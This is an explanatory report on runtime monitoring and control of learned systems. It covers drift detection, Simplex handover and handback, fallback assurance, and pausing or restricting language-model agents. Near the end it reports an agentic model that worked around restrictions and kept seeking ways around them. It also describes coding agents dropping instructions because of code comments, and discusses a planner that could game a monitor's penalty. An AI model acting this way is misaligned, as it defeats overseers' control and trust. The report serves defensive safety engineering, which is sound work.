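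A network can still be wrong, so Cairoli and colleagues add conformal prediction, a way of attaching an error guarantee to its output. The engineers keep some labelled states out of training. For each one, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means the network did badly on that state.

Suppose there are 999 of these states, and the network now gives the drone a 90% chance of being on time and a 10% chance of being late. "On time" then scores 0.1 and "late" scores 0.9. If 400 of the 999 scores are at least 0.1, the monitor gives "on time" a value of (400 + 1)/1,000, or about 40%. If only 19 are at least 0.9, "late" gets 2%. The monitor keeps every answer whose value is above the operator's allowed error rate. At a 5% error rate, only "on time" remains, so the monitor accepts the prediction. At 1%, both answers remain, so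 the monitor rejects the prediction as unreliable, and the supervisor can treat the case with caution.

At a 5% error rate, the remaining answers are guaranteed to include the correct one in at least 95% of cases. This guarantee can mislead when violations are rare. If 1% of flights are late, a monitor that always answers "on time" is right 99% of the time but misses every late flight. Cairoli and colleagues describe a variant that calibrates each answer separately, so the guarantee also holds for the late flights.

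The guarantee also requires the calibration states and the new ones to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Consecutive readings from one flight do not meet this condition, and neither do readings from a planner that has been learning since the calibration. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) shows how much a mismatch can matter. Its limit on the share of failures that a monitor misses is the sum of three terms:

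δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the miss rate the operator will tolerate, n is the number of calibration examples, and TV is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how far conditions in service differ from those in calibration. With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the limit is 6% if TV is 0 and 36% if TV is 0.3. An operator can seldom measure TV directly, and it may grow as the planner learns, so the guarantee could be weakest when drift is greatest. TRAC's predictor avoids part of this problem by sampling continuations from the agent in its current state.

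A language model can also be trained to supervise an agent. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one to follow a search agent's work and redirect it when necessary. The supervisor uses a quick yes-or-no judgement to estimate how much an intervention would affect the result, and writes a correction only if the estimate is high enough. Before training, it improved the agents' results by 1.84 points on average. After training, it improved them by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task.

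The result shows that a supervisor can step in early enough to help. But Shen and colleagues use "goal drift" for any case in which a sub-goal crowds out the main task, such as an agent that keeps searching for a film after it has found the actress it needed. Many such agents are merely inefficient, so the experiment does not show how well the supervisor would detect an agent committed to a different goal.

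### A proposal for making drift observable

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, proposes a monitor for use while every measurement is still within its limits. It builds on safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's account of how a series of small, locally successful changes can carry a system towards an accident. The proposal is for ordinary software services, and nobody has yet tested it on the goals of an AI component.

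The monitor records how activity is divided among kinds of work, and compares the current division with a fixed reference and with the previous measurement. For the drone, it might record the shares of trips with and without a charging stop. It measures changes as ratios, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 10% to 20%. It then calculates which limit the system would reach first if it kept moving in the same direction, and how far away that limit is. It can't estimate when the system would get there, because it has no model of how fast the system will move.

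Krasnovsky gives an example in which a program resends failed requests. In two test runs, retries made up 16.67% of all attempts, well below the 50% limit. The share was falling in one run and rising in the other, which a check against the limit alone would not show. When the limit was tightened to 20%, the calculated distance to it shrank from 1.394 to 0.193 although the program had not changed, and the monitor correctly reported the new limit as the cause.

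These preliminary tests used planned faults and limits that had no proven connection with real failures. Krasnovsky states that the projections "have not been validated as forecasts" and leaves to future work whether acting on them would prevent violations. For goal drift, the proposal offers a way to organise the evidence by recording changes in behaviour separately from changes in the rules.

### Telling drift from welcome adaptation

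All these methods detect change, but the operator wants to know whether the change is acceptable. CUSUM would raise the same alarm whether the planner stopped more often because it had formed a new habit or because the depot's charger had broken. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that no general test for goal drift exists yet and that distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation "remains an open challenge".

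*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes checking whether the governing objective has changed without authorisation. An agent that updates a related security library while fixing a login fault is still working on the fault. If it starts speeding up unrelated database queries, it has drifted. Drift is clear when the new work is unrelated to the task, but it is harder to spot in the drone's case, because charging stops on easy trips still look like part of a delivery.

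Drift can also look like an improvement. The coding agents that refused to write passwords into programs were following good security practice, and a reviewer might have been pleased. But the agents had abandoned an instruction because of comments in the code. Anyone able to edit those comments could use the same weakness to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction.

The operator can test an explanation by removing the supposed reason for the change. If the planner takes the river detour to avoid the headwind, it should fly direct in a simulation without wind. If it stops at the pad because the depot's charger is often occupied, it should stop less when the simulated charger is always free. If the behavior persists without its supposed reason, the planner deserves a closer look. The test works only if the operator can think of the right reason and simulate its absence. A planner may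 also fail the test because it has not yet learned about the new conditions.

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that an agent's behaviour can move far from its original pattern without breaking any written rules. For example, an agent that once mostly read files may now mostly send messages while using only permitted actions. The operator therefore needs to monitor the pattern of the agent's actions as well as whether they follow the rules.

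*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that a monitor with access only to the component's internal record can't rule out drift, because the same record may refer to different things in the world. If someone moved the location labelled "depot" in the drone's map, its log would still show successful deliveries to the depot. An operator could detect the change by asking a sample of customers whether their parcels had arrived.

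### When slow drift becomes normal

Once the operator accepts a change as an improvement, the monitor needs a new baseline, or it will keep raising the same alarm. But a monitor that updates its baseline automatically can miss gradual drift, as can an update gate that compares each version only with the last. Suppose the baseline is always the previous month's 1,000 trips, and the rate of unnecessary stops rises by half a percentage point each month. The first month has about 20 such stops and the second about 25. Chance alone often changes the count by four or five, so the increase doesn't justify an alarm. After a year there are 80 unnecessary stops a month, though no month has looked unusual compared with the one before. If the first month had remained the baseline, the increase would have stood out after three or four months.

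People make the same mistake with safety limits. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) calls it practical drift. In its example, operators of an automated aircraft might let the controller stay engaged for longer so that more aircraft can use the runway. As long as no accident follows, they stop seeing this as a violation, and each successful month makes the next relaxation seem safer. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites Rasmussen's finding that safeguards tend to weaken under pressure to save money. Because this weakening is predictable, the paper recommends watching for early signs of rising risk.

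A baseline that never changes would soon be useless too. If the operator fits larger batteries, the old rate of charging stops no longer applies, and keeping it would cause false alarms until staff ignored them. The operator can instead approve a new baseline for charging and keep the old one on file. The baselines for late parcels and low reserves should stay the same, because larger batteries don't justify more of either.

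## When to hand over control and when to return it

When a monitor raises an alarm about the drone's goal, the supervisor has to decide who should fly, with uncertain evidence and a deadline. If the supervisor takes control from the planner, someone must later decide whether to return it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that frequent unnecessary stops do not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

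### The time available

ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time between a fault and a hazardous event that could follow. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that a vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within this interval. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) divides the work into a detection time and a reaction time, which ends when the system reaches a controlled state. A supervisor's reaction consists of deciding, transferring control and recovering, so the condition is

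detection + decision + transfer + recovery < time to harm

The time to harm starts at the first action that serves the wrong goal. The system leaves the recoverable set when the time left before harm is shorter than the time recovery takes, so the supervisor must complete the first three steps before then.

Suppose a delivery is due 15 minutes after take-off, and the drone turns towards the charging pad at minute 4. It will land there at minute 8, and the depot is a six-minute flight from the pad. The fallback must leave the pad by minute 9, which gives the supervisor five minutes to detect the problem, decide and transfer control. If the supervisor waits for the drone to land, only one minute remains, so asking a person who takes two minutes to answer will make the parcel late whatever the answer is.

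If drift is so slow that CUSUM takes hundreds of trips to detect it, a supervisor cannot meet this condition for the first late parcel and can only limit how many more parcels are late.

The interval between a change in a component's goals and the resulting harm is hard to measure at both ends. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, carmakers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. Nobody can record when a planner's preference changed, and the operator also has to judge how late a parcel must be before the delay counts as harm.

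A faulty component can also use up the time needed to hand over control. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes how a program that runs too long or locks a shared port can delay both the decision module and the fallback. The remedy is a separate timer that restarts the whole system if either is delayed. In a test with a locked port, the system stayed safe during the restart and recovered.

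Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, describe a supervisor for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the supervisor had 25 milliseconds to calculate everywhere the car could be during the next second if it kept following its current command. If any of those positions touched a wall or a traffic cone, an obstacle-avoiding controller took over. They chose to look one second ahead based on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s.

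The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. Of these crashes, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with controllers trained by imitation, and a longer look-ahead eliminated them. The real car never crashed in 80 runs, but its track was so narrow that the supervisor let the learned controllers drive only 9 to 26% of the time on average.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the component has drifted, C the cost of a false handover, and L the loss that a justified handover avoids. Because drift lasts, L should include the later tasks that the component would also get wrong. Handing over costs (1 − p)C on average, and leaving the component in control costs pL. The supervisor should therefore hand over if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

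p > C / (C + L)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* describes their threshold as the probability at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start toxic chemotherapy.

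Suppose drift occurs in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of normal tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 cases of drift and flag 999 of the 99,900 normal tasks. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or 8.3%, would be correct.

The monitor can be useful even though most of its alarms are false. If a false handover causes a loss of 1 and a justified one avoids a loss of 50, the supervisor should hand over control whenever the probability that a handover is justified exceeds 1/51, or about 2.0%. Here 90 of the 1,089 alarms are justified, or 8.3%, so the supervisor should hand over after every alarm. The 999 false handovers cause a total loss of 999, while the 90 justified ones avoid a loss of 4,500.

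The answer changes if handovers cost more. In the table, L remains 50.

| Effect of a false handover | C | Threshold | Hand over at 8.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed planner flies a slightly slower route | 1 | 2.0% | Yes |
| The drone returns to base for inspection | 5 | 9.1% | No |
| The drone makes an emergency landing in a town | 50 | 50% | No |

The operator needs stronger evidence for the emergency landing. If a second monitor with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the probability of drift would rise to 89%. This assumes the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they rely on the same camera images or map.

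The frequency of drift matters just as much, and operators know little about it. If drift occurred in only 1 of 10,000 tasks, an alarm would be correct 0.9% of the time, and even the least harmful handover in the table would not be worthwhile. The harms involved may be no easier to estimate. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that the psychological and social harms of medical treatment are hard to put into numbers.

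The rule also compares handing over now with never handing over. A supervisor that can wait may get better evidence, but L usually shrinks while it waits. In the earlier example, no handover after minute 9 can prevent the late delivery, so if lateness is the only harm, L is zero from then on. The supervisor then has no reason to intervene on that trip, even if it is certain that the planner has drifted.

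### Learning when to switch

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each system separately. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing designs tend to switch too early. Their method learns a rule by trial and error while still guaranteeing safety. In aircraft simulations, it let the experimental controller fly more of the time than existing methods did.

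*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly reports that, in a flight simulator, a learned rule consistently outperformed one written by engineers. The recovery controller kept control once it had taken over, and the paper leaves returning control to future work.

### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex designs, a component whose control was taken away stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that retrains the component, a neural network, while it is disabled and then returns control to it automatically.

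The handover follows the usual Simplex rule, in which the fallback takes over if the network's next command would lead to an unrecoverable state. The network then continues in shadow mode, proposing commands without controlling anything. The software simulates each proposal for one step. It gives a large penalty to any proposal that would have led to an unrecoverable state and scores the others on how well they serve the task. The network learns from these results while the fallback is in control.

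Training the network on the fallback's commands would never teach it which of its own commands were dangerous. Phan and colleagues used a balancing pendulum to compare this method with penalizing the network for its own bad commands. Networks trained on the safe replacements still produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalized networks produced none.

Control can be returned to the network if a simulation shows that it could run the system for a number of steps without triggering another handover. A simpler option is to wait until the system is well clear of the switching boundary. Phan and colleagues did this for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would leave the rover less than 0.41 m from an obstacle. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away,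 so it cannot immediately trigger another handover.

The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback took over in 456, which allowed about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then ran the network without supervision, starting from 1,000 points. Before retraining, it had produced an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it produced an unrecoverable command in 8 and reached the target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than the retraining, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations that the rover met.

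The other case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The controller must keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. It cannot remove insulin once the patient has received it, so the fallback can only turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without supervision, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. Retraining also raised the network's average score for glucose control from 824 to 2,402.

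These are large improvements, but the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, and the pancreas network had started out unusually bad. Both systems also had a precise test for a dangerous command. A goal monitor provides a less reliable training signal. If the operator penalised the drone's planner for every handover, and the monitor detected only landings on the pad, the planner might learn to avoid the penalty by hovering beside the pad.

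### Dynamic Simplex

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) argues that switching to the fallback and switching back need different methods. Switching to the fallback has to be fast, because the danger may be immediate. The decision to switch back can take longer, because the fallback is keeping the system safe, but it needs to look further ahead so that the system doesn't run into the same danger again.

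Their simulated car has a learned controller and a slower autopilot as its fallback. To decide whether to hand over, a small neural network estimates each controller's speed and risk of collision in the current conditions, and the car uses the controller with the better score. To decide whether to hand back, a planner simulates many possible journeys through the next three stretches of road, with changes in weather, traffic and the state of the cameras. At each step it scores a choice of controller as

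speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty

The penalty grows with the number of switches so far. It doesn't apply to handovers, because a car should never stay in danger to avoid a switch.

On a motorway track, the median run took 607 seconds with the fallback alone, 565 with a design that never handed back control and 362 with Dynamic Simplex. The learned controller alone took 291 seconds but had many collisions. The benefit of handing back control was clearer on a suburban track, where Dynamic Simplex finished all 30 of its runs and neither the fallback nor the design without handback finished any.

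Luo and colleagues also tested a version that decided on handbacks as quickly, and with as little lookahead, as on handovers. On the motorway it handed back control 4.7 times per run on average, compared with 3.0 for Dynamic Simplex. With the centre camera permanently blocked, it failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, while Dynamic Simplex failed to finish 6. Dynamic Simplex's longer planning for handbacks took 0.94 seconds on average, which would be too slow for avoiding a collision but is acceptable for deciding when to hand back control.

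These results don't include a proof of safety, because the handover decision in the tests relied on a network trained on simulated driving. Luo and colleagues allow for adding a verified check. Neural Simplex already has such a check, but before returning control, it forecasts only the behavior of the component and the system that component controls, while Dynamic Simplex also considers changes in the surroundings.

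The two designs are also based on different assumptions about what went wrong. Dynamic Simplex leaves the component as it is and waits until conditions are safe for the component to drive again, which makes sense if the problem was a rainstorm. Neural Simplex changes the component, which makes more sense if the drone's planner has come to prefer the charging pad, because better weather will not change that preference.

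### Switching back and forth

Control can pass back and forth many times if there is no gap between the condition for handing it over and the condition for returning it. Musau and colleagues return control only after the learned controller has shown safe behaviour for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds. Luo and colleagues do not return control at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes. They also first run the controller that is about to take over in shadow mode, so that it has up-to-date information about the car.

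Even a single abrupt switch may do harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives pacemakers as an example of devices that are sensitive to small changes in control. It proposes averaging the two controllers' commands and gradually changing the weight given to each. Averaging can work for a speed or a steering angle, but not for a choice of goal, because an average of the routes to the depot and the pad could take the drone to a field between them.

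Doubt about the goal can also cause a slower kind of switching between the planner and the fallback. Suppose the fallback takes over whenever the drone turns towards the pad, and returns control once the drone is back on the route to the depot. The planner turns towards the pad again, and the cycle repeats until the parcel is late or the battery is low. The drone is in a safe position and on the right route at every handback, so a rule based on its physical state would allow each one. A limit on automatic handbacks would stop the cycle. For example, after two handbacks on the same trip, the fallback could keep control until the drone landed.

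### Responses short of a handover

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a later version of the medical rule, with two thresholds. Doctors do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without further tests above the upper one. A supervisor could likewise respond to moderate suspicion by requesting more evidence, such as a second monitor's verdict or a comparison with the fixed planner's route.

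It can also restrict the component while it investigates. For example, an agent that is moving customer records could keep permission to read and copy them but lose permission to delete. Suppose a needless restriction costs 0.2, and a justified one avoids 40 of the possible loss of 50. If a full handover costs 5 when it is false and the probability of drift is 8.3%, the average costs are:

- 4.1 if the agent continues without restriction
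- 4.6 if the fallback takes over
- 1.0 if the agent loses permission to delete

The restriction is by far the best choice here, although the evidence would not justify a full handover.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching the response to the severity of the possible harm and the remaining safety margin. A robot that is slightly uncertain might slow down or look again, while one that has lost a safety-critical sensor may need to switch to its fallback immediately. The survey also recommends explicit limits on what a system may do in a restricted mode. Without them, an agent that can no longer delete records might overwrite them instead.

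### Handing over to a person

People are too slow to prevent many collisions and falls, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection. It describes people as better suited to handling ambiguous situations, answering questions of permission and choosing how to recover, provided there is enough time. Doubt about a component's goal is often a problem of this second kind. For example, a dispatcher may know that the depot's charger is broken and recognise at once that the stop at the pad is sensible.

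An emergency button is little help to someone who doesn't know what is happening. The survey therefore recommends telling the person the current task and state, what the monitor detected, which actions are available and how much time remains. The record should show who had control, when it changed and that the person accepted it. Otherwise the operator may rely on the software to act while the software waits for the operator. The survey also recommends measuring how quickly and how well people take over under a realistic workload.

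Frequent false alarms add to that workload. With the monitor in the earlier example, a fleet of 50 drones making 500 trips a day would produce about five alarms a day, but only about one every two days would be real. Because 92% of the alarms would be false, an operator who dismissed them all would usually be right, but would miss every case of drift that the monitor had caught.

### Returning control when the goal was in doubt

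If the planner lost control because it was flying too fast near a boundary, a safe position and a lower speed may be enough to justify returning control to it. But they don't show whether the planner still prefers the pad, because moving the drone doesn't change the planner's goal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a system resume only after someone has resolved the original problem and renewed the system's authority to act. When a component's goal is in doubt, this favours the original Simplex practice of requiring a person to re-enable the component.

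The operator should first look for the cause, because retraining the planner with the same flawed learning signal would probably bring the charging habit back. The operator could correct the signal and meanwhile restore the last accepted version of the planner, if that version did not already have the habit. A retrained planner is a new version, so it should pass the same checks as any other update before it flies.

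Only trips on which the accepted and suspected goals require different flights provide evidence about the goal. Suppose an alarm has raised the probability of drift to 8.3%, and a drifted planner would stop at the pad on half of such trips, while a sound one never would. Each such trip without a stop halves the odds of drift. Three clean trips reduce the probability to 1.1%, below the 2.0% threshold for a handover, and seven reduce it to less than the original 0.1%. If a drifted planner would stop on only one trip in ten, getting below those two levels takes 15 and 43 clean trips. The operator should wait until the probability is well below the handover threshold before returning control, so that one more weak alarm does not immediately reverse the decision.

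These figures depend on the trips providing independent evidence and on the planner behaving in tests as it does in service. They also apply only to the original planner. If the operator has retrained it on the same test trips, it may have learned only to pass those trips, so the operator should keep some trips out of the retraining.

In shadow mode, the operator can compare the planner's proposed routes with the accepted objectives without risking a delivery. But the planner encounters only the situations that the fallback creates. If the fallback always arrives with plenty of charge and never passes near the pad, the planner may never have reason to propose a stop.

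The operator could then return control in stages, starting with low-value parcels that have tight deadlines. A late delivery would do little harm, and an unnecessary charging stop would still reveal the wrong priority. Mistakes on easy trips would also do little harm, but those trips would reveal less about the charging habit.

A fallback that only has to prevent a collision can return control within seconds. Investigating the planner's goal could take days or weeks, especially if the planner needs retraining, and the fallback may have to make all the deliveries during that time.

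## Is there a simple fallback that can be trusted?

If engineers take three weeks to investigate the planner, the fallback has to fly the whole fleet in the meantime. For 50 drones that each make ten 15-minute trips a day, that is 2,625 hours of flying. Trusting a fallback for that long requires much more evidence than trusting one to take over for a few seconds to avoid a collision.

### What "simpler and proven" requires

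A fallback is easier to trust if its task is narrow, as Sha's formula implies. A fallback that has to deliver parcels therefore needs more evidence to be trusted than one that only has to land.

Engineers must also state the conditions in which the fallback works. If they tested it only in winds of up to 12 m/s, they have no evidence that it can land the drone in a wind of 15 m/s. This matters especially for a fallback, because it often takes over when something unusual has happened. The supervisor therefore has to monitor both the planner and the wind, and make the drone land before the wind exceeds the tested limit.

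Before the handover, engineers need evidence that the fallback can be trusted. Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, and it takes a long time to establish even modest ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, its chance of running another n hours without failing is only about 50%. If they have also examined the design and have good reason to believe that it contains no serious faults, they can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as they have tested. They would then need roughly 260 hours of testing for the three weeks of deliveries. Without that knowledge of the design, 2,625 hours of testing would give them only about a 50% chance of completing the deliveries without a failure.

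This reasoning assumes that the system will go on behaving as it did in the tests, which is reasonable for a fixed planner but not for one that keeps learning.

The fallback also has to be independent of the component's faults. If both planners read the depot's location from the same map, and somebody enters it incorrectly, both will plan a route to the wrong place.

### Aircraft, cars and robots

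Independence is easiest to achieve for an aircraft that only has to stay inside a permitted area. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, AI flies an unmanned aircraft, a conventional navigation system detects when it leaves the area, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI. The conventional systems need only the aircraft's position, and engineers can verify them by established methods because neither uses machine learning.

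A car's fallback also needs to know what is around the car. Automatic emergency braking is an obvious candidate, and simple versions work without machine learning, but braking prevents only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Crude braking can also disrupt normal driving. The main software may recognise a cardboard box that the car can safely drive over, while the emergency system detects an unknown obstacle and brakes hard.

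Stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. The robot then needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help. Shutting down a nuclear reactor can also be complex and require expert operators.

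Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple fallback exists. An automated shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception on a public road, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it would not need it on its own isolated track. The drone's operator could use only routes that always have a landing site within reach.

Engineers can also provide different fallbacks for different conditions. The drone might land immediately when it is over farmland but follow a surveyed route to a landing site when it is over a town. Software then has to recognise which condition applies. If it mistakes a town for farmland, the drone will try to land immediately over the town, even if the landing fallback itself works correctly, so engineers have to verify the recognition software as well.

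### The fuel computers of an Airbus A340

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London began to lose engine power over the Netherlands, although it had plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between its tanks. According to Rushby, the two compared their condition, and the healthier one controlled the data bus, the shared line to the aircraft's other systems. Both computers had faults, but the selection rule rated one healthier and gave it control even though it could not send anything over the bus. Further backups stayed inactive because the computers indicated that they had not both failed.

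Rushby worked from an early bulletin. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007), the final report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, supports most of his account but is more cautious about why the faulty computer kept control, concluding that the other computer "may have been" in worse health. Rushby also says that two engines failed. According to the report, the first ran down, but the second recovered when the pilots opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines, with almost 23 tonnes of fuel left.

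Crews had reset both fuel computers on the previous flight and again before departure. Soon after take-off the display showed a fault in one of them, and the crew later tried to reset it without success. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that automatic transfer from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight. The first engine lost power about eight hours after that. According to Barnett, the crew received no timely warning. A separate unit supplied data for a second low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored the data because at least one fuel computer still appeared to be working.

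The aircraft therefore had backups, but the rules for using them depended on whether the computers appeared healthy, not on whether fuel was reaching the right tanks. A drifted planner would pass any such health check because its hardware and software work properly. The drone's supervisor should decide based on results it can observe separately, such as the drone's position and the time remaining.

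Another weakness of the selection rule was that comparing two computers always produces a winner, even if neither can do the job. Before a handover, the supervisor should check that the fallback meets a minimum standard and is in better condition than the component.

### Failures with a common cause

Suppose the planner fails on 1 flight in 10,000, and the fallback would also fail on 1 in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 flight in 100 million. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a satellite receiver they share, both fail on 1 flight in 100,000, which is a thousand times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they cannot reduce it by improving the planner or the fallback.

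Multiplying the failure rates can also be wrong when the two share no equipment. Suppose both fail only in fog, which affects 1% of flights, and each fails on 1% of foggy flights. Each still fails on 1 flight in 10,000 overall. Even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail on 1 flight in a million, which is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate the independence that the multiplication requires. To show by testing that both fail together on no more than 1 flight in 100 million, engineers would need about 300 million flights without a joint failure. A fleet making 500 flights a day would take more than 1,600 years to complete them. They do think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence, or find signs that it is absent.

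Some situations are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case. Two teams that built their perception systems separately could both omit it from their tests.

The main software and its safety system can also fail together if they share a model of the surroundings. Several proposed safety systems for cars check the main software's planned movements against the same model it used to plan them. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the check will approve a path straight through them. Designers can give the safety system its own perception, which might treat everything it detects as an unknown obstacle with a margin around it, but the two models will sometimes disagree and cause false alarms.

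Combining the sensors' results into one model avoids the disagreements, but the whole system then depends on the part that combines them. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software that combined the readings kept changing its classification of her, so it never established where she was going.

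Shared software and timing can also cause joint failures. Rushby cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, as an example of a poor recovery action. Its navigation computer shut down after a software error, and the backup had already shut down from the same error because it ran the same program. Sharing a processor can also cause a joint failure, for example when a program runs too long and delays the fallback.

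A better argument is available if the fallback is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "possibly perfect". Suppose engineers are 99% confident that the drone's fallback is free of faults. Even if a faulty fallback failed every time the planner did, the probability of both failing on a flight would be no more than

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This calculation multiplies the planner's failure rate by the engineers' doubt about the fallback's design, so it assumes only that a planner failure is not a sign of a fault in the fallback. It does not require the two systems to fail independently. The engineers' 99% confidence must also cover the sensors and power supply, because even a perfect program will fly to the wrong place if it receives the wrong position.

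Goal drift weakens even this argument. A planner that has come to prefer the charging pad may fail on every urgent trip instead of on 1 flight in 10,000. If so, the upper limit on the probability that both the planner and the fallback fail on those trips rises from one in a million to 1%, which is the engineers' doubt about the fallback alone.

Extra layers can still be useful even if nobody can prove they are independent. Nuclear plants usually have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits while it continues to run, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to provide the safety guarantee. The limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, where a second AI system would correct most of the first one's mistakes and conventional emergency braking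 would deal with the rest.

### Pausing a language-model agent

An operator can pause an agent, remove some of its permissions, undo its actions, or pass its work to a less capable model or a person. Pausing needs the least knowledge of what has gone wrong. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends that the stopping mechanism run outside the agent's reasoning, with system privileges that the agent cannot change. Engineers can verify such a mechanism in the same way as other software.

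A stopped agent may still cause harm. If it is stopped after moving 6,000 of a company's 10,000 customer records to a new system, staff may find some customers in the new system and others only in the old one. The agent may also have started other agents or background tasks that continue without it. Casper and Mindermann leave how to retire agents safely, including how to end such tasks, to future work.

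OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not revealed. After pausing access, the company wrote new tests based on these incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

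OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI restored limited access with these safeguards.

The evidence that the safeguards work is encouraging but thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. But a replay does not recreate the original situation exactly, and the model may act differently each time. The company also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though it doesn't say how much work the model did in that time.

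The pause also caused relatively little disruption, because the model was only in limited internal use. A hospital that relied on an agent to manage its appointments would need another way to manage them as soon as the agent was paused.

### Removing permissions and undoing actions

Removing a permission from an AI agent resembles keeping an aircraft inside a permitted area, because ordinary software can enforce the limit. Such software can refuse every request to delete a record without working out why the agent made it, and engineers can verify that software. This fallback works only if the agent cannot do the same harm with the permissions it keeps. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but its new model often kept looking for a way around it. A set of permissions that contained one model may therefore fail to contain the next.

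The operator can also slow the agent down. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" that first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a complete shutdown. Limiting an agent to ten record changes a minute instead of 1,000 gives a person 100 times as long to intervene before it does a given amount of damage. Slowing the agent does not help if the first change is unacceptable.

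Casper and Mindermann report proposals to bundle an agent's actions into groups that the operator can reverse as a unit. Databases already offer something similar in transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. If the agent moves customer records in batches of 100 and each batch is one transaction, an interruption won't leave a batch half finished.

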